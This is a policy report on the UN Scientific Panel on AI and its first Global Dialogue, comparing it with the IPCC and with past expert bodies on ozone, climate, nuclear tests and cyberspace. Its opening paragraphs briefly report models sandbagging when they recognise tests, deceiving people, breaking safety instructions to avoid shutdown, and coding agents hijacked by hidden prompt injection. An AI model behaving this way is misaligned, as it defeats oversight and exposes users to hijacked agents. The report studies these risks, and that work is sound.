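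Tests also become less useful over time. A model may have seen a public test's answers during training, in which case a high score shows memory and not ability. Other tests become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. Once every leading model scores that well, the test can no longer show which is the most capable.

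Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. If a government tests whether a model could help a criminal break into a power grid and the model does badly, it may lack the skill, or it may have noticed the test and held back. The Panel reports growing evidence that models deceive people, and some have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down. A reassuring test result may therefore be less reliable when the model is more capable.

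The Panel found that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents, and that the risks of many agents acting together are still poorly understood. It writes that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and reports a growing number of cases in which they already do. Outsiders can also hijack agents by hiding instructions in the documents and code they read. Attackers using this method got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

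The Panel says that adding a human reviewer, even at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes". It suggests using people where a task is uncertain, depends heavily on context or requires ethical judgement. The finding is relevant to the human role in military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, but the Panel's mandate prevents it from applying the finding to the armed forces.

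The Panel had unusually concrete evidence on cyberattacks. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 after they began using advanced models to look for them. These fixes make users safer, but an attacker with the same model could look for the same kinds of bugs.

The Panel counted more than 40 types of tools that governments and companies use to govern AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Most governments, even in advanced economies, lack staff with the technical knowledge to keep up. The Panel thought that rapid international action on shared standards could help prevent a "race to the bottom" between competing companies and countries.

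The evidence dilemma is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but it does not establish how much evidence is enough to justify acting. Someone could use it to defend almost any precaution, including a costly rule against a danger that never appears. An early rule can also lock in the wrong requirement, such as a test that models have already learned to recognise. The Panel's mandate leaves governments to decide when the evidence is sufficient. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres said at the launch, "my message to governments is simple: do not wait". His advice was a reasonable political judgement rather than one of the Panel's findings.

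The members did not always respect this line. They wrote that companies need "legal incentives" to develop safer systems, which comes close to recommending a law. They also described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and frontier developers. They may be right on both points, but a UN panel that recommends a larger role for the UN gives some support to the American suspicion that advice will turn into governance.

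The break-in at Hugging Face happened in the same month the report came out. It gave researchers a real case of hundreds of agents acting together, which the Panel had just listed among the least understood risks. A yearly report will often miss such events, so the thematic briefs may be more useful to officials. The Panel plans briefs on subjects including child safety, the environment and how well governance tools work, and can add more as problems arise.

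### Two days in Geneva

The Panel's co-chairs presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July. The resolution limits the Dialogue to two days a year and schedules it alongside existing UN conferences, alternating between Geneva and New York. This saves money and helps small delegations, which may be unable to afford another trip. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first session.

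The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries took part. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170. Both counts are far higher than the number of governments at the AI summits, but lower than the "193 nations" Guterres mentioned in his speech.

Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The organisers held thematic discussions and panels with companies and campaigners, but ministers still read out national statements, and the list of speakers ran over from the first day into the second. Tammsaar set a modest aim, "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", according to an automatic transcript in the United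 Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

Guterres also asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods for evaluating their risks. Countries that test in the same way can use each other's results. He proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system that children can reach, with independent oversight. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the meeting he was opening could not deal with them.

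Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, supported the European Union's statement and called international cooperation essential if AI is to serve humanity as a whole, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. On the second day, UN agencies presented a catalogue of their AI projects. Only 87 of the 623 projects involved more than one UN body, so the poor coordination that the High-level Advisory Body complained of in 2024 had persisted.

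After the meeting, López and Tammsaar published a summary, as the resolution required. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, as long as countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them needs sustained investment.
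- Respect for human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be part of every stage of AI's development and use.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

These are the co-chairs' observations, which governments did not negotiate, so the United States did not have to accept or reject the sentence about the UN. The second area is close to what China and the Group of 77 had asked for in February, and human rights are a European priority. Few governments would object to protecting children.

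None of the four areas covers loss of control, shared tests for frontier models or incident reporting. The Panel had told the same meeting that nobody can reliably keep control of highly autonomous systems, and Guterres had asked for common baselines. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes similar themes and emphasizes computing power, skills and investment in developing countries. Governments at the New Delhi summit had chosen similar priorities five months earlier.

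According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaign groups wanted the co-chairs to include bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats, among other things. The four areas contain no such bans. The co-chairs could not accurately have said that governments were converging on a ban on mass surveillance, since some of the governments taking part practise it.

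### The Panel beside two other expert reports

The obvious comparisons are the IPCC, the climate panel on which Macron modelled his 2018 proposal, and the International AI Safety Report. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, published the first version of the Safety Report in 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio chaired it and had "ultimate responsibility" for the text. Governments named advisers who commented on drafts but could not veto any wording. DSIT records that a full edition followed in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Another came out in 2026.

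Table 10. Three expert bodies

| | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and other organisations nominate them, and a scientific bureau elected by governments selects them | The chair leads a team of writers, and governments name advisers |
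| Do governments approve the text? | No | Yes, line by line for the summary | No, but their advisers comment on it |
| Speed | First report in about three months, then one a year | A full assessment every five to eight years, with special reports in between | First report about six months after the Bletchley summit, then about one a year |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate science, effects and possible responses | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
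| Rivals' part | American, Chinese and Russian members, despite the US vote against | China and Russia belong, while the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave | The United States and China both named advisers for the first version, and Russia did not |

The two AI reports overlap a good deal, partly because Bengio helps to lead both. The UN Panel also cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, the remark about developers' goodwill and the judgement that current governance tools are insufficient. Agreement between the reports on these points therefore amounts to roughly one expert opinion rather than two.

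The Safety Report and the UN Panel still serve different readers. The Safety Report covers the dangers of frontier models in more depth, which suits governments with their own testing institutes. The UN Panel also covers farming, schools and the thousands of languages that AI handles badly, which matter more to most UN members. The Panel's mandate comes from all UN members, whereas the Safety Report grew out of the much smaller Bletchley summit.

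### Independence or ownership

Governments cannot edit the UN Panel's report. At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates go through the summary of each report line by line until nobody objects. This takes time and can weaken the wording, but it makes officials read the summary closely, and a government that has accepted every sentence cannot easily dismiss the science later. Supporters of the IPCC credit this process with much of the IPCC's standing among governments.

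With AI, the same procedure would let the two leading powers veto parts of an account of what they and their companies are doing. The United States might fight the passages that treat the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger, and China might fight those on surveillance and media control. The approved text could be as vague as a summit declaration. Approval would also slow the Panel down, and developers now replace their leading models within months.

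Because the Panel is independent, no government has committed itself to the findings, and a minister who dislikes the report can truthfully say that officials never agreed to it. Governments can nominate candidates, vote on the list, question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year and ask the Panel to take on new subjects. But a country that voted against the members has little reason to do any of this.

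As a compromise, governments could comment on a draft and the Panel could publish its replies. This resembles the Safety Report's use of advisers and might add a few weeks. Officials would have to engage with the evidence, and the Panel would catch more mistakes like the one about jobs. Powerful governments would probably send the most comments, but everyone could see which comments had changed the text.

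For rival states, a panel that doesn't need governments to approve its reports seems the better choice. Line-by-line approval works when governments want a common account but disagree about the wording. The United States objected to the UN producing an account at all, so a veto would have let it block the report without making it more likely to act on the findings. The argument is weaker for the other 190 or so governments, many of which might have taken the report more seriously if they had helped approve it.

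The Assembly did leave room for governments to reach agreement in a separate text. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold intergovernmental talks to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report will inform the meeting. Because the two texts are separate, the scientists can describe loss of control as the evidence supports while diplomats negotiate over whether to call it a priority.

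That negotiation could easily fail. Governments adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but Russia's draft on the two bodies divided them in November 2026. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, it may also decide whether to continue both bodies on their present terms. By then the Panel may have published only one full annual report.

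## When expert bodies have changed what governments do

One annual report will provide little basis for judging the Scientific Panel. But governments have received expert advice on other shared dangers for decades, sometimes alongside their rivals, and there are records of how they responded.

### How advice reaches a government

Suppose an expert body finds that a certain kind of AI agent can copy itself to other computers without permission. The finding could affect a government in several ways:

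- It may settle a disputed fact, so that ministers stop arguing about whether such agents exist.
- Officials may copy the experts' definition of "copying without permission" into a law or a reporting form.
- A campaign group or an opposition politician can cite the finding against a reluctant minister.
- Officials who worked with the experts may go home better informed and knowing their counterparts abroad.
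- Rival governments can bargain from the experts' text when neither would accept the other's draft.

Some of these routes are easier to trace than others. If a law repeats a report's definition word for word, the definition's origin is obvious, but a minister who changes her mind after a briefing may not know what persuaded her. Studies of influence are therefore likely to detect borrowed wording but miss some of the persuasion.

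### Two accounts of influence

Haas (1992) set out the best-known theory in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. He argued that these experts have the most influence when officials understand a problem too poorly to know what their country's interests are. The officials ask the experts to interpret the problem and adopt some of that interpretation as their own. The influence lasts if the experts gain positions in ministries and international secretariats.

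According to Haas, experts can reduce uncertainty about how a physical or social process works and the likely results of acting on it, but governments do not go to them for guesses about other states' intentions. This seriously limits how much experts can help rival states, which may race out of distrust even when they agree on the dangers.

The issue covered seven groups of experts, on subjects from whaling to nuclear arms control. Its studies traced what each group believed and did, then compared policymakers in one country over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. These comparisons are better evidence of influence than the fact that advice came before a decision. But experts may be most active where governments already care about a problem, so the comparisons cannot fully separate cause from effect. In one case, British and American economists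 planning the post-war economy got their way only on matters removed from political conflict. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases, which makes it hard to know how often experts fail.

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues concluded that scientific advice is more likely to work when it is credible, relevant and legitimate all at once. Credible advice is scientifically sound, relevant advice answers a question its users have, and legitimate advice comes from a process they consider fair. Cash and his colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. A related paper by Cash, Clark and Alcock compares American water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts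 and North Atlantic fisheries.

These qualitative comparisons risk circular reasoning, because people who have acted on a report are likely to call it fair and relevant afterwards. The subjects are also very different from military rivalry. The three qualities still help show what an expert body has to trade off. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Scientific Panel's success depends on balancing credibility with political legitimacy.

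### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the "ozone hole".

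In 1986, an international assessment with about 150 contributing scientists gave negotiators a common account of ozone chemistry. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Because the cause of the ozone hole was still uncertain, the negotiators agreed to review the limits at least every four years and to convene expert panels before each review.

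The panels calculated in 1989 that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would keep rising even if every country obeyed the Protocol. Engineers from industry helped them work out which uses of CFCs had substitutes. In London in June 1990, governments decided to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. A second assessment found that ozone was thinning in spring and summer over populated regions, and in Copenhagen in 1992 governments brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries got more time, and money to help them switch.

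There is strong evidence that atmospheric science changed policy, but weaker evidence that these panels did. Governments tightened the limits each time the scientific findings got worse, as one would expect if the science were driving them. But they also heard from other scientists. In March 1988 a group led by NASA blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, and within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. In May 1989, before the panels had finished their first reports, governments meeting in Helsinki called for an end to CFCs by 2000. The panels' own contribution was probably to the details, such as which chemicals to add and how quickly industry could give them up.

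Other factors also favored limiting CFCs. DuPont could hope to sell the replacements, and the Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. American officials had estimated that the benefits to the United States, mostly from fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs.

Compliance with the agreement has proved easy to check. In 2018, without needing to inspect any factories, scientists sampling the air found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries reported making almost none. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

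### Climate

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC stated that human activity was substantially increasing the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and that this would warm the planet. That December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty, and in May 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The US Senate approved it by 92 votes to 0.

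The IPCC clearly helped by giving negotiators a shared account of the problem that every government could cite and that wasn't the work of any single government. A Briton, a Russian and an American chaired its three working groups. It is less clear whether there would have been a treaty without it, because governments had created the IPCC when they were already worried, and a severe American drought in 1988 had brought climate change to public attention.

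Every country could accept the convention partly because it required so little. It set the aim of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate and made states report their emissions, but it set no binding limits. Wealthy countries were to aim to return to their 1990 emission levels by 2000, but American emissions that year were well above the 1990 level.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. The Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that countries choose their own targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement and that emissions have kept rising. In October 2026 the UN projected a further 2.2 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1.2 degrees Celsius) of warming this century, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*.

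The advice may still have had an effect, because emissions might have risen faster without it. Some countries have cut their emissions a great deal, and Britain's are roughly half what they were in 1990. Cheaper gas and the decline of heavy industry explain part of that drop, so how much the IPCC contributed is unknown. There is good evidence that it influenced the treaty, but only weak evidence that it influenced emissions.

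### What happened when the United States left

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC, the climate convention and dozens of other international bodies. The withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the treaty notice in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the bodies wasteful, captured by hostile interests or a threat to American sovereignty. American diplomats gave similar reasons a month later for opposing the UN's AI panel.

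A government cannot formally leave the IPCC, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the US withdrawal explains. It can only stop attending, nominating authors and paying. The United States had been doing this since early 2025, when it missed a plenary session for the first time since the IPCC's founding. NASA also ended its contract for the technical staff of the working group on cutting emissions.

American scientists have stayed involved, and 55 people from American institutions are helping to write the next set of reports, although their government nominated none of them. Universities and charities have raised money for their travel. But the American government has given up its say over the wording of the reports, which was its main protection against conclusions it disliked.

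Money is a bigger problem. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, around $67 million, but gave nothing in 2025. The IPCC's trust fund has lost roughly 30% of its value in recent years, partly because other countries' support has been uneven, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The IPCC costs only about $9 million a year to run, so a few wealthy governments could fill the gap.

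The remaining members have also been quarrelling over when to publish the next reports. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed to agree for the sixth time running, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those who want some of the reports to come out after a UN "global stocktake" ends in 2028. The stocktake assesses the world's collective progress on climate change and is meant to guide later national targets. The dispute began in 2024, while the United States was still attending, so the US departure cannot have caused it. In early December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, said that work could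 continue only "under very difficult conditions".

The IPCC has therefore survived the loss of its largest funder, at least for now. Emissions policy has suffered more. A UN report in October found that the world was losing ground and that the United States was a big reason, according to the Associated Press' *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). Leaving the IPCC did not itself raise American emissions, but the same administration dropped domestic emissions policies at the same time and has stopped reporting national emissions to the UN. Outsiders can estimate carbon dioxide from energy use quite well, but gases from farming and land are much harder to estimate.

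### Listening for nuclear tests

In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists first tried to agree on how to detect nuclear tests. Meeting in Geneva, they concluded that a network of about 180 stations would be enough to monitor a ban. New data from American tests then suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The two sides disagreed over how many inspections a ban would need, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

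In 1976, disarmament negotiators in Geneva adopted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. It brought together seismologists from both blocs and neutral countries, and it met regularly for the next twenty years. Its narrow task was to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and work out what the system could detect. Governments would judge whether that was good enough for a treaty. This let American and Soviet scientists work together even when their governments were not negotiating a ban.

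The Group also tested its designs in trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, with stations in dozens of countries taking part. In the 1991 trial, the Soviet Union and the United States each ran one of the four data centres, so each could analyse the readings itself instead of relying on the other's summary.

Governments began to negotiate a complete ban in January 1994 and adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty's seismic network, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, closely followed the Group's work. The evidence that the Group influenced the network is unusually good, because the experts' design can be compared with the treaty's. There is little evidence that the seismologists made anyone want a ban. Governments came to want one with the end of the Cold War, when Moscow and then Washington stopped testing.

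The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China signed but did not ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that a country could still cheat by hiding a small nuclear explosion. The treaty's monitoring network operates nonetheless, and it detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017.

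The seismologists had some earlier help from political thinkers. According to Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), an American epistemic community played a key role in creating a shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. Adler found that the community was made up of several factions with some common ground against their opponents, so experts may not need to agree on everything to be influential.

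### Rules for cyberspace

Since 2004 the UN has convened a series of Groups of Governmental Experts on how states should behave in cyberspace. Their members represented their governments, and many were diplomats. They could adopt a report only by consensus. In 2013 they agreed that international law applies to what states do online. In 2015 a group of 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law.

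On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack and the 2017 NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine and cost companies worldwide billions of dollars. Russia denies responsibility.

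The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, largely because of a dispute over how the law of self-defence and armed conflict applies online. Every UN member endorsed the norms again in 2021. By 2024 American officials were warning that Chinese state hackers had gained hidden access to American power and water systems, which China denies. Even if the Americans are right, the norm is of limited help to them because it covers damage, and an intruder waiting inside a network has not yet damaged anything.

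The experts changed what governments say. Ministers now cite the norms when they accuse another state, and many governments have published their views on how international law applies. It is much less certain that any government has called off an attack because of the norms. They may have done more good than the record shows, since broken promises are easier to document and nobody can count any attacks they prevented.

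### What separates the cases

Table 11. Four expert bodies and what governments did

| | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear tests | Cyberspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | Modest, and mostly to a few industries | High, across the whole economy | Giving up explosive tests | Giving up useful means of sabotage |
| Substitutes | Available within a few years | Poor in 1992, much better now | Computer models and old test data, for experienced nuclear powers | Few that are as cheap or deniable |
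| Can others measure compliance? | Yes, by sampling the air | Mostly, with help from national reports | Yes, except for very small tests | Only slowly, and with disputed results |
| Did rivals' scientists take part? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 20 years | Mostly diplomats |
| What governments did | Ended almost all CFC production | Adopted a treaty while emissions rose | Built the network, but the ban is not in force | Agreed norms that some then broke |

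The cost of complying seems to matter most. The IPCC did well by the standards of Cash and colleagues, because its science was credible, it answered a question that governments had asked, and it gave them all a say in the process. Emissions still rose, because burning less coal and oil was expensive for almost everyone. Governments could solve most of the ozone problem by regulating a small number of chemical companies. The cost also depends on what substitutes are available, and experts can sometimes help to find them, as the engineers on the ozone panels did.

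Measurement helps only if a government minds getting caught. Anyone can estimate how much carbon dioxide a large country emits, but a country that misses its target faces few consequences. The problem is more basic in cyberspace, where a state can break a norm and plausibly deny it.

Scientists from rival states took part in the climate work as well as in the two more successful cases, so their participation does not guarantee results. It probably helped most on nuclear tests, where Soviet officials would have had good reason to distrust a detection network that Americans had designed alone. The four cases differ in too many ways to show exactly how much each factor matters. They are also among the best known, so they may make expert bodies look more influential than they usually are.

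A limit on training frontier AI would share some of the worst features of these cases. It could be as costly as cutting emissions, with no obvious substitute for the banned model, and a hidden breach might be hard to prove. A shared definition of an AI incident, or a tested method for exchanging incident reports, is closer to what the seismologists worked on.

### Had governments already decided?

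Governments choose which experts to consult and when, so they may ask for advice only after deciding what to do. The cases partly support this objection. The Helsinki call to end CFCs came before the panels' first reports, and there was no treaty that needed the seismologists' design until the Cold War was over. The cyber experts were largely government officials writing down what their governments would accept.

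A government that has decided to act still has to decide what to do. In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol wanted to limit CFCs and thought halving them was reasonable. By 1990 they had agreed to eliminate CFCs. They probably hadn't settled on elimination in 1987, because they would then have had little reason to sign a treaty that required only a 50% cut.

Britain's reversal on CFCs is a better test of expert influence because its government did not want the advice. Britain had a large CFC producer, ICI, and resisted deep cuts for much of the 1980s. Margaret Thatcher's government then changed sides and in March 1989 hosted a conference in London to press for stronger action. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, and the American-led findings of 1988 had made its cause hard to dispute. ICI was developing substitutes by then, so science was not the only reason for the reversal,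 but it is difficult to explain the change without the science.

Timing also weakens the objection, because nobody can design a worldwide detection network in the few months when leaders want one. The test-ban negotiations opened in 1994 and took less than three years, but the Group of Scientific Experts had been meeting for more than 17 years before they began.

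## Whether international advice has shaped national AI policy

The experts who advise governments on AI have had much less time to shape policy than the seismologists had, but many countries already have AI policies that could show their influence. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 95 countries had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. Canada's, published in 2017, is usually considered the first.

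### What would count as influence

Imagine that a country starts requiring hospitals to test AI systems before using them. Four kinds of evidence could link this rule to an international report, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- A citation: the health ministry mentions the report, perhaps in a footnote that an official added after ministers had decided.
- Borrowed wording: the rule repeats the report's definitions or requirements, so whoever drafted it had probably seen the report or a copy of its text.
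- A stated reason: the government says that it introduced the rule because of the report.
- A changed decision: without the report, the government would have introduced a different rule or none.

The order is only rough. A government may credit the UN to make its decision look respectable, while a borrowed definition can change who has to obey a law without anyone announcing it.

Showing that a report changed a country's decision is hardest, because nobody can observe what the country would have decided without it. Comparing the country with a similar one that received no advice does not solve this, because governments copy each other. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) measured copying by counting the exact five-, eight- and ten-word phrases shared by pairs of documents on AI in schools. It gives an example involving Utah, West Virginia and TeachAI, an education initiative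 that publishes a template. Utah might have copied the template or West Virginia, and a count of shared phrases cannot show which.

Governments can also write similar texts independently. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) examines governments' public lists of the AI systems they use. It warns that these lists may look alike because officials face the same administrative problems and have few terms for describing AI. To show that one government influenced another, a researcher would need evidence of a connection, such as a shared template, technical help or an account from the officials who made the choice.

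Shared advisers make it even harder to tell whether international advice has shaped policy. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Scientific Panel, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the High-level Advisory Body, chaired another. If the code resembles one of the international reports, that may be because the same person worked on both.

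Governments often ask for advice on plans they have already made, so the best available evidence of whether advice shaped a policy is usually a series of dated drafts from before and after the advice arrived.

### The OECD definition

A group of more than 50 experts prepared the OECD's AI Principles, which governments adopted in May 2019 as a non-binding recommendation. They consist of five values, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research. The same document defines an AI system, and the OECD updated that definition in November 2023.

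*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares the definition with similar wording in several laws. Table 12 traces two of the definition's phrases, one about an AI system's objectives and one about the environments it affects.

Table 12. Two phrases in six texts

| Text | Date | Objectives | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OECD definition | May 2019 | "human-defined" | "real or virtual" |
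| US National AI Initiative Act | In force January 2021 | "human-defined" | "real or virtual" |
| Deal between European Parliament negotiators | March 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "physical or virtual" |
| Updated OECD definition | November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "physical or virtual" |
| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "physical or virtual" |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "physical or virtual" |

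The American law repeats the main sentence of the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word. Congress could have reused its own definition from a 2018 defence act, which described AI partly as systems that think or act like people. The OECD therefore probably changed what Congress wrote.

Biden and Trump then used the 2020 law's definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. One was Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American AI, which he signed days after revoking Biden's main order on AI safety. Both presidents could use the definition because it describes AI without prescribing policy.

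The evidence from the European Union is stronger because it includes borrowed wording, a stated reason for the change and an earlier draft for comparison. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI by listing programming techniques. Negotiators later dropped the list. When they reached a deal in December 2023, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, said the new text "aligns the definition with the approach proposed by the OECD". The Council wanted clear criteria for telling AI from simpler software, according to the statement quoted in *OECD.AI cited by government and other institutions*.

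It is less clear who borrowed from whom. The European Parliament's negotiators had agreed on "explicit or implicit objectives" by March 2023, according to Akin Gump's *EU Parliament negotiators have reportedly agreed to amend the draft EU AI* (2023), eight months before the OECD adopted the phrase. They had also changed "real" to "physical". The OECD (2024) told its council in an implementation report that it made the same change partly to match "other international processes". Most EU countries belong to the OECD and the Commission takes part in its work, so some of the same officials may have helped with both texts.

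The wording of Colorado's AI law could have come from several sources. Cavello and colleagues' timeline links the law to the updated OECD definition, while the book's chapter on Colorado traces it to a draft of the EU act and a US federal agency's risk framework, both of which also drew on the OECD. Colorado's legislators may never have read an OECD document. The state later postponed the law.

A definition matters because it determines which systems a law covers. The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the book's chapter on the 2023 update, argues that the new wording covers traditional weather forecasting, which few people would call AI. She also argues that it leaves out the data used to train AI systems, and these problems carry over when governments copy the definition.

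The definition matters less for the dangers of frontier AI, because a law can cover a model without requiring anyone to test it. Lawmakers took much of their vocabulary for the most powerful models from other sources. Researchers at Stanford University coined "foundation model" in 2021, and drafters of American federal bills, Biden's executive orders and California's law on frontier AI adopted it. The EU wrote its own definition of general-purpose AI and used the amount of computing used in training to identify the models that need the strictest rules.

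### The OECD Principles

By the end of 2023, 46 countries had signed up to the Principles, and 41 of them had a national AI strategy. These totals cannot show that the Principles led to the strategies. Canada and Finland both published theirs in 2017, two years before the Principles existed.

Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies draw on its AI Principles. Denmark and Ireland put the Principles into guidelines for the public sector, and Mexico referred to them in its advice on personal data. Several governments cite the Principles as a reason for their policies, but this evidence comes from governments reporting to an organisation that was assessing its own success.

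The same governments said the hardest part was turning such general values into practical measures. Several thought the Principles would not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation or other measures. One said more work might be needed to judge whether the Principles were effective, particularly against risks from frontier systems.

### UNESCO's assessments

UNESCO's members, then 193 countries not including the United States, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation asks governments to protect human rights, fairness and human oversight, and UNESCO offers to examine how ready a country is to follow it. UNESCO hires national experts to study the country's laws, institutions and skills, according to IT Edge News' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. The experts write a report on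 what the government should change.

The usual figures count every country that has taken part, whether or not it has finished. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes a UNESCO statement that it has "worked with nearly 60 countries" and adds that efforts to implement the Recommendation are at an early stage. Kazakhstan, for example, only began its assessment in 2026. No official count seems to exist of completed assessments or of the laws and strategies that governments changed afterwards, so the effect has to be judged country by country.

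Chile was the first country to finish UNESCO's assessment and has the best-documented result. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked with the science ministry for less than a year. The aim from the start was to update Chile's 2021 AI policy. The government presented the new version in May 2024, and the Chilean site indicelatam.cl reports that it included all of the assessment's recommendations.

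If that is right, the assessment had a large effect on the policy's contents. But the government had already decided to revise the policy, and the ministry that would use the recommendations helped produce them, so some may have been the ministry's own ideas.

In January 2026, after a UNESCO assessment that took about a year, the government of Laos announced that the findings would guide its first national AI strategy, according to Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026). Once Laos publishes the strategy, readers can compare it with the assessment. In El Salvador, the authorities presented UNESCO's findings alongside priorities for reducing unequal access to technology, which also appear in the country's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.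 The timing suggests a connection but does not show whether the assessment changed those priorities.

In other countries the assessment came after the main policy. Egypt used its report to map progress under a strategy it already had, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. Bangladesh wrote a strategy in 2024 and completed its assessment in November 2025. India's government launched its report in February 2026 with help from the IndiaAI Mission, an existing national programme. These assessments may affect later revisions but cannot have caused the original plans.

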